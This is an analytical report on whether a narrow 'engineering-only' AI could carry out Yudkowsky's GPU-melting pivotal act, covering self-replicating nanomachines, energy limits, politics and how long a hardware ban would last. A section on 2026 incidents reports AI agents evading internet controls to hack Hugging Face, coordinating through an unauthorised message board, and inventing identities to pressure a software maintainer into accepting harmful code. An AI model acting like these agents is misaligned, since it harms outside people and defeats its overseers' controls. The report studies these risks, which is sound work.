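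Self-copying machines would have to place atoms very accurately. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that a basic self-copying assembler would contain at least 70 million atoms. At that size, if one atom in a million were misplaced, each copy would have roughly 70 errors. If the rate were one in a billion, about 93 per cent of copies would have none. Some errors would be harmless, and a good design would tolerate others, as Drexler pointed out. Cells survive many errors because they constantly check and repair themselves, but a machine that did the same would need more parts.

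The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations for many of the main ideas. Researchers had moved single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope and had triggered some simple reactions, slowly and with great difficulty. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators, which would hang from cables that nobody can make. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

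Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The finding is also about what people could predict in 2006, and a more capable AI might be able to calculate some of what the committee could not. It would still lack the experiments needed to check its calculations.

### How far AI has got

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AI can now also help design new proteins. In 2025, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported that AI-designed proteins had protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxin. It also reported designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps.

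These are real molecular tools, but none of them can copy itself. Cells make the proteins, using ribosomes, energy and ingredients that the designers didn't have to invent. A self-copying machine would have to gather its own materials, power itself, follow instructions and make all its parts, including the ones that make the other parts. Freitas's basic assembler has 70 million atoms, roughly ten thousand times as many as a typical protein, and they would all have to work together.

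Moving parts are better understood, because many exist in nature. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which researchers built a natural rotating protein into a tiny device and stopped and restarted it by adding and removing zinc. But these are all water-based machines of the kind Smalley accepted, so they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could build the dry, diamond-like machinery in Drexler's factory.

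### Sixty doublings

Self-copying matters to the GPU-melting example because it turns one machine into a useful quantity. Suppose the first machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and the developer wants a tonne of them. The total mass has to grow by a factor of 10^18, which takes about 60 doublings. That is two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day. After 50 doublings the machines weigh only about a kilogram altogether, and the last ten turn that into a tonne.

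Neither speed is absurd by the standards of living things. Freitas says that the fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and he cites Drexler's estimate that a molecular factory could make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas's own minimum for a small assembler is about 100 seconds. But bacteria divide that fast only while they have food and suitable conditions. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that real machines would also wear out, get damaged or move on to other work.

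Energy is a more definite limit. Freitas uses a figure of about 100 million joules per kilogram of new machinery, or 100 billion joules for a tonne. That is about 28 megawatt-hours, or what two or three American homes use in a year. The difficulty is delivering it quickly, since the last doubling alone needs half of it. At one doubling a day, the last doubling takes an average of about 0.6 megawatts. At one an hour, it takes 14 megawatts. That is more than all the visible light the noon sun casts on three hectares of ground, even using Freitas's highest figure for that light and assuming no losses.

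An early machine could be far less efficient. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a first-generation assembler that would need 3.8 billion to 15 billion joules per kilogram to copy itself, or 38 to 150 times Freitas's figure. At one doubling an hour, the last doubling would need about 0.5 to 2 gigawatts, comparable to the output of a large power station. At one doubling a day, it would need 22 to 87 megawatts. So an inefficient design might have to grow slowly, or stop well short of a tonne.

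Nearly all this energy eventually becomes heat. Freitas was mainly interested in runaway machines that convert the living world into copies of themselves, and he calculated when their heat would start to slow them down. If the machines take 100 seconds to copy themselves and the Earth's average surface temperature is limited to 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius), this happens when they weigh about 50 million tonnes in total. A single tonne is far below that mass, but 14 megawatts of heat in one building could still overheat the machines inside it.

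A shortage of materials could also slow the machines down. The diamond-like designs Freitas examined use eight elements, some of which are scarce in living matter and ordinary rock. Sulphur would cause the longest delay, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. An hourly doubling would then take 41 hours, and 60 doublings would take more than three months. A factory could buy sulphur, but a swarm in the wild would have to gather it from its surroundings. A designer might also find a recipe that needs less of it.

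These limits affect how quickly a developer could go from one machine to a tonne of them, which would take days to months for most plausible figures. Copying once an hour instead of once a day saves less than two months, which hardly matters if the first machine takes years to build.

### Designing without trying things out

How long the first machine would take depends partly on how much an AI could do by thinking. Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently powerful mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world would not find it difficult to become independent of human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as his example because, he writes, detailed analysis, which he doesn't name, has already shown a minimum of what it could do. He may mean Drexler's analysis, which the National Research Council considered. The Council thought the performance of such machines could not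 be predicted.

The AI would also have to learn on problems that are cheaper to attempt and then succeed at something very different, since Yudkowsky notes that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much. This would be hard for any AI, and harder for one that has learned from puzzles and simulations instead of human writing, because it wouldn't have read engineers' accounts of their failures.

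In an online argument in 2022, an engineer objected that design is only a small part of engineering. On the hardware and software projects they had worked on, coming up with a solution had probably taken less than one per cent of the total effort, and the rest had gone into making it work. If that is typical, an AI that produced a design instantly would save about five weeks on a ten-year project.

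The engineer listed many steps that take time no matter who does the designing. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year or more during it. New chips took about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in a factory that already had the right machines. An AI couldn't simply take over a factory and have it make something else, because people still have to adjust the equipment, load materials and finish the assembly. Then the first version wouldn't work, and the team would have to find out why, change the design and order more parts.

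Reading the documentation would not be enough either. The engineer's example was the F-1, the rocket engine that powered the American Moon missions. Workers built each engine by hand, and each had quirks that nobody wrote down. Even a perfect design could fail because a contractor connected the wrong pins.

The one-per-cent figure probably understates how much a better designer could do, because much of the other 99 per cent consists of finding and solving problems, which is also thinking. If waiting for parts makes each attempt take 12 to 15 weeks, ten attempts take between about two and three years. An AI that needed only two attempts would finish in about six or seven months. To do this, it would need a simulation good enough to avoid most of the mistakes a human team would make, but not a perfect one. It is much less clear that this is realistic for molecular machines than for bridges,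 which engineers have centuries of experience with.

Another participant replied that the engineer was picturing the wrong kind of technology. Living things copy themselves from simple, abundant ingredients and grow into large, complicated structures without a supply chain. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, develops this argument. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can make almost any protein, given the right instructions. Some proteins help to make other materials, such as bone in animals, so cells can build with more than protein.

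Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good designer to do better than nature. Evolution moves by small changes, each of which generally has to be useful by itself, so it can't easily redesign something from scratch. It also relies on proteins, which mostly keep their folded shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think this weakness made proteins easier to evolve, and that an engineer wouldn't have to accept it. They grant that an AI would need to run some physical experiments, but doubt that this would slow a superintelligence down much.

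The engineer agreed that the rest would follow once the first self-copying machine existed, but said somebody would still have to build that one. Building it might require a long chain of tools that don't exist yet, each needed to make the next. The engineer thought a machine that could also carry out instructions as complicated as finding and melting a chip factory would be vastly more complex than anything laboratories were working on.

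Algae are tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and simple chemicals, so self-copying is physically possible. But every alga alive today came from an earlier alga, so we can't infer from them how hard it is to make the first one. A developer might avoid some of that difficulty by adapting living machinery, as many biotechnologists expect future manufacturers to do. However, algae can't recognise or melt a GPU, and Smalley's question about what such machinery can build would apply to this approach too.

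The engineer's objection shows that construction would probably take at least months, and possibly years if the chain of tools is long. It doesn't rule out an AI succeeding eventually, and the engineer acknowledged this about a superintelligence. But even a short delay may be too long for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's window before AGI spreads is three months to two years, and one delivery of parts takes about three months. Two years would allow seven or eight attempts, which might be enough for a very good designer if nobody interfered and the developer could start immediately.

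Some of those attempts would also be hard to make safely. A team could test a motor or a single arm as often as it liked, since neither can copy itself, and could test complete machines in a sealed room. But a sealed room can't reproduce the open world, so the first test under real conditions would be the release.

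## Can the act be done without predicting how people respond?

If the release goes to plan and the machines start melting GPUs, the companies, universities and armies that own the chips will want to stop them. Bacteria and bad weather may also get in the machines' way, but people can learn about the machines and change their plans in response, so somebody has to anticipate what they will do. An AI that does this isn't engineering-only. If the operators can do it instead, the AI might need little more than chemistry and physics.

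Most of the debate on this question is about what governments would do to the team, but people are involved in the act much earlier, and in different ways. The breakdown below, by kind of knowledge and then by stage, is this report's own. Yudkowsky and his critics don't present the problem this way, and others might divide it differently.

### Four kinds of knowledge about people

Interpretation is knowing what an instruction means. An AI told to melt "AI chips" has to know whether its operators would include the graphics card in a gaming computer. Knowledge of the built world covers what people have made and where they keep it, such as data centres, power lines and hospitals. Strategic prediction is working out how opponents will react. Persuasion is knowing what to say or do to get someone to cooperate.

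A behaviorist genie could know a great deal about the built world but would have only a crude grasp of strategy and persuasion. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about interpretation, and how much of it a genie needs is still an open question.

Strategy and persuasion are hard to separate. An AI that can predict how a minister would respond to each of a hundred letters can choose the letter that works. So there's little point in forbidding persuasion while allowing detailed strategic prediction, and an engineering-only AI has to go without both.

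| Stage | What somebody has to know | Kind of knowledge | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the target | Which chips count, and what "only" rules out | Interpretation, built world | Operators, if they can write it all down |
| Build in secret | What staff, suppliers, rivals and police will notice | Strategic prediction, persuasion | Operators |
| Release | How the machines will spread, and when opponents are least ready | Built world, strategic prediction | The AI for the spread, operators for the timing |
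| Find and recognise chips | What the chips look like and where they are | Built world | The AI, given samples and maps |
| Avoid harm to hospitals and other services | Which computers people depend on | Built world, interpretation | Both, and neither completely |
| Meet countermeasures | How opponents will hide, shield or redesign chips | Built world, strategic prediction | The AI for the technical moves, operators for the rest |
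| Stop | When the job is done, and whose order to obey | Interpretation, strategic prediction | Operators |
| Deal with the aftermath | What governments and the public will accept or do next | Strategic prediction, persuasion | Operators |

The AI could handle only one of the eight stages, finding and recognising the chips, with knowledge of matter and machinery alone. Five of the stages involve strategic prediction. The idea could still work, because the human operators already know a good deal about other people. But some of that knowledge is hard to convey to the AI, and some of it may not be good enough.

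### Secrets, hospitals and the order to stop

The team has to keep the project secret for the months or years it spends buying parts, building laboratories and hiring people. The engineer who stressed how long construction takes also listed ways the secret could get out. Outsiders would wonder about the enormous factory, technicians would get drunk and brag, and competitors would notice something odd and try to hire the staff. An investor who learned the secret might bring in the government. Human managers can deal with some of this without the AI's help, since companies and armies do keep secrets.

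Raising the money is a less obvious problem. The engineer expected the equipment to cost billions of dollars and thought an AI could plausibly earn that on the stock market, citing a hedge fund that averaged 70 per cent a year for two decades. At that rate, $10 million takes nearly nine years to become $1 billion. A better trader might be quicker, but share prices depend on what investors expect and fear, so an AI that trades well is predicting people, even if only as a group. A company that already has the money could skip the trading.

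Sparing hospitals would take more than a map of where they are, because the chip in a medical scanner may be identical to one in an AI laboratory. The difference lies in what people use it for, which no machine can determine by examining the chip. The number of GPUs in one place helps a little, since a room with ten thousand of them can't be a medical scanner. However, one data centre might train an AI model in one hall and hold patients' records in the next. The operators could warn hospitals to move their records first, but the warning would also prompt everyone else to hide their chips.

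Perhaps the machines could report doubtful cases and wait for a person to decide, much as Yudkowsky's cautious burrito-maker reports its side effects. If the world has 10 billion processors and one in a million is doubtful, twenty people who spend ten minutes on each case would finish in about ten working days. If one in a thousand is doubtful, they would need 40 years. So operators can make these decisions only if the AI settles nearly every case without them.

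Developers already have this difficulty with much weaker systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models. Painter said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies rely on other AI systems to watch the agents.

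Yudkowsky's version of the act has to last as long as necessary and then end, so somebody must be able to order the machines to stop. That person could use a secret code, which can be checked without any knowledge of people, but a valid code doesn't show whether the sender was coerced. Telling a willing operator from a coerced one takes the kind of understanding the AI is meant to lack. The operators could split the code among several people in different countries, which makes coercion harder but also lets any one of them block the order.

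### Arrest and seizure

In the November 2021 discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government, or a coalition of them, to back the team. Without that backing, the commenter thought, the nearest authority would arrest everyone as soon as the act took place, confiscate the AI and force the team to use it for other purposes. Whichever state got there first would then have a superweapon.

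Yudkowsky answered that the machines would also be a deterrent. If they can do everything the act requires, it is probably not much harder to have them melt other things, or to show convincingly that they could. A government would presumably hesitate to send in the police if it might lose its tanks and radios.

The engineering seems right. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, knows what would trigger it and would rather back down than fight. Someone has to judge this for several governments at once, and the AI can't. In the separate 2022 argument, the engineer was sceptical that threats would work at all. States don't generally negotiate with terrorists, and a team that makes threats must already be protected from a search warrant or, in some countries, a missile strike. A deterrent also gives up some of the original safety, because the machines must accept orders to melt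 things other than GPUs.

Yudkowsky conceded most of the point about politics. Even with alignment solved, he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out a pivotal act in anything like the current world. He also didn't expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a deliberate one. The least implausible routes he could think of were for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to form a sealed-off team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He thought the political problem looked a lot less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it.

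The commenter doubted that Singapore would be enough. Bigger states would be very tempted to seize the AI and the team, and a small country that had just destroyed a great deal of other people's property would face severe legal and diplomatic pressure. Someone replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that can find and melt arbitrary objects, but this relies on deterrence again, which somebody would have to manage. The commenter also worried that researchers might by some miracle solve alignment and still fail because nobody had worked on the political part.

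A recent and much milder case gives some idea of how authorities react when an AI company's models break into another company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and a demand for documents on 9 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group sued on 29 September for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit completely without merit. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and argued that developers should pay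 for the damage their systems cause.

None of these measures would take away OpenAI's models, and the first came about two months after the intrusion. I wouldn't read much into the delay, since the intrusion was unintended and hit one company. An army that had just lost its computers would start with something more forceful than a letter. The case does suggest that a developer can have a fairly serious accident and keep its freedom for a while. That would help a team that is still building in secret, but not one whose machines are already melting chips in every country.

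### Does the team have to become a government?

Another critic took the objection further in 2022, arguing that after the GPUs melted, every government would regard the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. The governments would then rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a more hostile world and with a stronger reason to race. So the AI would have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. Even then, keeping society from collapsing would probably mean taking over as the government or persuading the existing governments to go along. The critic thought an AI that could do all this safely would not be much easier to build than a fully aligned one, and that being "freakishly skilled at designing nanomachines but nothing else" would not be enough.

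If the critic is right, the pivotal act isn't minimal, because a narrow engineering task would end up requiring a world government.

I think the claim about armed forces is the weakest part of the argument. The team has to defeat armies if the act depends on the team's survival, but if the machines carry on without the team, the police can arrest everyone on it and the chips will still melt. A defender of pivotal acts replied roughly that an AGI could produce machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. The defender, who said this wasn't meant as a realistic plan, also suggested using AI-driven propaganda to avoid angering governments, but an engineering-only AI couldn't carry out persuasion on that huge scale.

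Machines that keep working after their makers are gone would remove most of the need for strategy after release. Nobody would have to negotiate or make threats, and if the team destroys its AI and notes beforehand, there may be nothing worth seizing. This is the most promising version of the act for an AI that knows nothing about people.

### Chips the machines don't recognise

The critic called the idea cute but bet that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. A participant in the 2021 discussion had already described how chip designers would work out which features the machines use to identify GPUs, then design an AI chip without those features. Ordinary processors can also do much of the same work as GPUs, so a definition that is hard to evade might have to cover many of the chips people use for other purposes.

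Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million of the world's 10 billion processors are targets and the machines misclassify one chip in 10,000. They would miss 1,000 targets and destroy about a million other devices. If designers then started disguising AI chips as ordinary ones, the machines would have to accept a looser match. If that led them to destroy one ordinary processor in 100, they would wrongly destroy about 100 million devices, including some in ambulances and water plants.

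Disguising a chip's computing power would be harder than disguising its shape, but a limit on computing power has gaps too. One commenter imagined machines that destroy anything capable of more than 10^15 operations a second, except humans, presumably because a brain might exceed the limit. Ten chips that each perform 2 × 10^14 operations a second together reach twice this limit without any one of them exceeding it. Yudkowsky's rule against systems with more than one networked GPU covers that case, but it requires the machines to work out which chips are connected. The commenter also asked about projects that spread a calculation over thousands of home computers, which are connected mostly by ordinary internet traffic and aren't housed in one building that the machines could identify.

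The AI could prepare for much of this without any psychology. People who design codes and locks usually assume an attacker will do the most damaging thing that a given budget and the laws of physics allow, and they design against that rather than guess what a particular attacker is thinking. An engineering-only AI might be very good at listing every kind of chip that could train a large model and finding what they all have in common, such as needing a lot of electricity and giving off a lot of heat.

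This is a better answer to the evasion problem than anything I found in the 2021 and 2022 arguments, but the more capable the AI assumes its opponents are, the more the machines have to destroy to be safe. It also covers only technical moves. A government could put its AI chips in the basement of a children's hospital. That would protect the chips only because the team cares about the children, so an AI that doesn't model people would not anticipate it unless somebody had told it.

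The machines could receive new instructions as opponents adapt, but then whoever controls the instructions controls the machines, and opponents again have a reason to arrest the team. Fixing the definition permanently before release would prevent hijacking, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake or calling the machines off. I don't see a way to have the benefits of both. A defender in the 2021 discussion accepted that the team might need further moves to keep rivals from recovering, and argued that anyone capable of the first move would be capable of those too. That is probably true of the engineering, provided the team is still free and still has its AI.

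Keeping the AI is hard because it presumably runs on GPUs, so the machines would have to spare the team's own data centre. Opponents could learn from that exception what a protected data centre looks like and try to imitate one. That single building would also become the most valuable military target on Earth.

### Leaving the strategy to people

If the strategy can't be avoided, perhaps the AI can do only the engineering and leave the rest to people. A commenter in the forum discussion of Ngo and Yudkowsky still thought something like this was promising. The developers would hide so much about the physical world and human biology that the AI couldn't model the world well enough to take it over. They would give it only the facts it needed for useful answers and use only solutions that people could verify or test.

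This would suit a molecular motor, but it suits the swarm poorly. The AI can design a general-purpose machine without location data, and the operators can load the maps afterwards, but the machine has to work in real cities that the AI has no information about. Releasing the swarm is the only full test, so a strict rule about testing would also forbid the act itself.

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that at any point people will be doing whatever AI systems can't, and he used this as a reason to expect AI's effects to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said his own view included something similar. Before AGI, he expected AI to add one ability that people lack to industries that are otherwise mostly human, but not to make possible whole new things that depend on many such abilities.

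The GPU-melting act requires a superhuman ability to design machines that copy themselves. I think it also requires a superhuman ability to outwit every major government at the same time. The operators would have to do that with ordinary human intelligence, against opponents who are just as intelligent and have far more staff.

Still, a team with one extraordinary tool has some advantages. It chooses when to act, and its opponents don't know there is anything to prepare for. It might also stay ahead for a long time in a purely technical contest. Chips take months to make, so opponents could only occasionally try a new disguise, and an AI able to design the swarm could probably counter each one much faster.

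The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it also had a large army and economy, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because using the bomb for that purpose would have killed huge numbers of people, and machines that only melt chips would be easier to use. But the Americans had the weapon and the experts, and they still lacked an acceptable way to turn the weapon into lasting control over a rival. A team whose AI is good only at engineering would have the same problem. My guess is that people could manage the surprise but would be unlikely to hold off several large states for decades afterwards.

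Yudkowsky also doubted that scientific talent comes separately from general intelligence. He told Ngo that he had trouble picturing a system that was superhuman at research because it specialised in science, but no more generally intelligent than a chimpanzee. He allowed that people could deliberately build almost any kind of mind if they knew how. If he is right that the two normally come together, an AI able to design the swarm would also be intelligent enough for strategy. It would lack facts about people, and the division of labour would depend on keeping it from learning them.

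### What agents did with technical tasks in 2026

An AI with a purely technical task may still find that the easiest way to finish it involves influencing people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw this happen in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

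Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the agent kept looking for a way to complete a difficult task, and deception was one of the ways it found. A task that called for knowledge of software led the agent to use strategy and persuasion.

AISI is rightly careful about how much it concludes. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and they hadn't told the agents to leave people alone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible without going outside its scope, although agents also overstepped in runs with proper instructions. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that their actions were real. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. Those nine runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and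 accounts that later agents found and used.

The Hugging Face intrusion also started as a technical test. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days.

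Whether newer models are better behaved depends on the test. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI, which is judging its own product, says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be true, since a model might overstep less often in ordinary work and more often on hard cyber tasks.

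None of these models is an engineering-only AI, since they all learned from human writing. The incidents show that a technical assignment doesn't make a system engineering-only if it already understands people. A developer couldn't give a leading model only chemistry problems and assume that it would leave people out of its plans. The incidents support Yudkowsky's restriction, since an agent that didn't know what a maintainer was couldn't have tried to fool one.

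We can't tell from the incidents whether a restricted AI would start learning about people once they stood in the way of finishing a task, as Shah feared. METR has asked for access that might help answer this. According to the news site The Decoder, it wants thorough investigations to include experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to see how the behaviour changes. Researchers could remove as much material about persuasion and deception as possible, set the same difficult tasks, and see whether the agents stayed with the technical problem or worked out how to deceive people anyway.

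## How long would destroying the hardware hold off dangerous AI?

Even if the team survives the politics and its machines melt every AI chip on Earth, the factories that made those chips could make more. The critic and the defender who argued about pivotal acts in 2022 agreed that melting the GPUs isn't pivotal unless something also keeps people from replacing them. The time gained therefore depends on whether the machines destroy only the chips, destroy the factories too, or permanently stop anyone from making AI chips.

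### Chips, factories and a lasting ban

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled during 2025, so they sold roughly 13 million that year.

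According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are estimates. Most of those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of use.

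If the machines left the factories alone, the interruption would be short. A factory can make a new batch of chips in a few months, and batches already in progress would be ready sooner. At the average rate for 2025, the factories would then produce a million H100-equivalents every four weeks. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists shipments totaling about 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and at that quarter's rate the factories would replace the whole stock in 13 months.

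A rival wouldn't need all the world's AI chips to build a dangerous system. Epoch estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing what people see on social media. If a dangerous system needs a million H100-equivalents, melting 90 per cent of the stock would leave enough for two such systems.

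Rebuilding destroyed factories would take much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, even with working suppliers and experienced engineers. After the act, every chip company would want the same specialised equipment at once, which would slow rebuilding, though governments might speed it up by waiving permits and paying for work around the clock.

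A factory that makes phone processors could probably switch to AI chips sooner than anyone could build a new factory. The machines would therefore have to destroy much of the chip industry, and people would lose their supply of new phones, cars and medical equipment along with the GPUs.

A lasting ban, enforced by a treaty or by machines that keep melting chips, would prevent rebuilding. But it wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the chips they still had.

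### Better software

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

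Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies, so it is a poor guide to how much computation a developer needs for training. But it does suggest that a dangerous AI, once trained, might soon run on very little hardware.

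Nobody knows whether either trend would continue after the act. Researchers test new methods by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so without chips they would probably discover fewer improvements. But they would also have a much stronger reason to look for methods that need few chips, which today's developers can often ignore.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the machines destroy all the AI chips and all the factories that could make them. Let N be the number of chips a dangerous system needs today, and g the factor by which better software cuts that number each year. Production restarts after R years, and the factories then make p chips a year. The delay, T, is the time until they have made enough:

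p(T − R) = N × g^(−T)

The left side is the number of chips people have made since production restarted. The right side is the number a dangerous system needs by then, which falls as software improves.

Suppose N is 1,000,000, p is 200,000 and R is two years. If g is 3, T is about 2.4 years, by which time the factories have made about 74,000 chips, which is enough. If g is 1.5, T is about 3.3 years. These inputs are not forecasts, and nobody knows the true value of N. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used for research and for serving about a billion users. A yearly output of 200,000 would be about 1.5 per cent of what the industry sold in 2025.

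The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where the factories survive.

| Assumption | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Software stands still until production restarts | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Output is 20,000 chips a year | 3.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Output is 13 million chips a year | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Production restarts after five years | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
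| Factories survive, restart in six months and make 13 million a year | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |

In most rows the delay is only a little longer than the time until production restarts. Once the factories are running again, they can make a million chips fairly quickly, and with fast software progress a rival needs far fewer. The exception is when software improves slowly and output stays very low. If a dangerous system needs ten times as many chips as assumed, N is ten times larger and the delay grows by about a year if g is 3 and nearly three years if g is 1.5. Dividing p by ten has the same effect.

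The model omits several things that would make the delay longer. In the model, every new chip goes to one rival, but hospitals, banks and armies would also compete for them. If the rival got a tenth of the chips, the delay would be the same as with an output of 20,000. The rival would also have to install the chips and train the system. Epoch allows three to six months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, and training can take months more.

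Correcting the model's other omissions would shorten the estimated delay. In the model, no chips survive and output never grows, although the industry's quarterly sales have been more than doubling each year.

T is also longer than the time gained, because the rivals would have needed some time to build dangerous AI anyway. With a T of 2.4 years and Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, the act would gain between about five months and just over two years. Even that time would be less useful to alignment researchers than it looks, because the machines would also have melted the chips they need for experiments.

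Suppose instead that a ban stops production for good, but S chips survive in hiding. Those chips would be enough for a dangerous system after ln(N/S)/ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the previous section's invented example, the machines missed 1,000 targets. With N again a million, a single rival who collected all of them would have enough after about six years if g is 3, or 17 years if g is 1.5. Under Yudkowsky's stricter one-GPU rule, the ban would work for about 13 or 34 years, respectively.

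Those last two figures require software to become a million times more efficient, and there is presumably a limit to how efficient it can get. If no dangerous AI can run on fewer than 10,000 chips, however good the software, a ban that leaves 1,000 could work forever. If one GPU is eventually enough, no ban on hardware will last unless it covers nearly every computer or something also slows down software research. Whether a ban could work permanently therefore depends on the minimum hardware that dangerous AI needs, which nobody knows and melting the chips wouldn't reveal.

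### Stuxnet and Osirak

States have destroyed equipment before to delay dangerous technology, mostly to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Two well-known attacks of this kind were impressive operations, but their results were less so.

Stuxnet was malicious software that seems to have been aimed at the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how it could have worked. It set the motors to speed up for 15 minutes, towards a speed at which the spinning tubes would probably break. About 27 days later it slowed them down for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it repeated the cycle. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

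Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues call the link to Stuxnet preliminary, because up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges broke each year anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

Estimates of the delay vary. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration privately thought the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but that other experts were more sceptical. A later report from Albright's institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute also pointed out that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, so losing 1,000 could have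 mattered more than it seems.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed and completely destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that destroying the Osiraq reactor did little to delay an Iraqi bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make ranged from about one to eight kilograms a year, and a bomb needs at least five. To collect enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive rods about 1,200 times without the French technicians or international inspectors noticing. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

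After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from prison and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He thinks the raid may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb.

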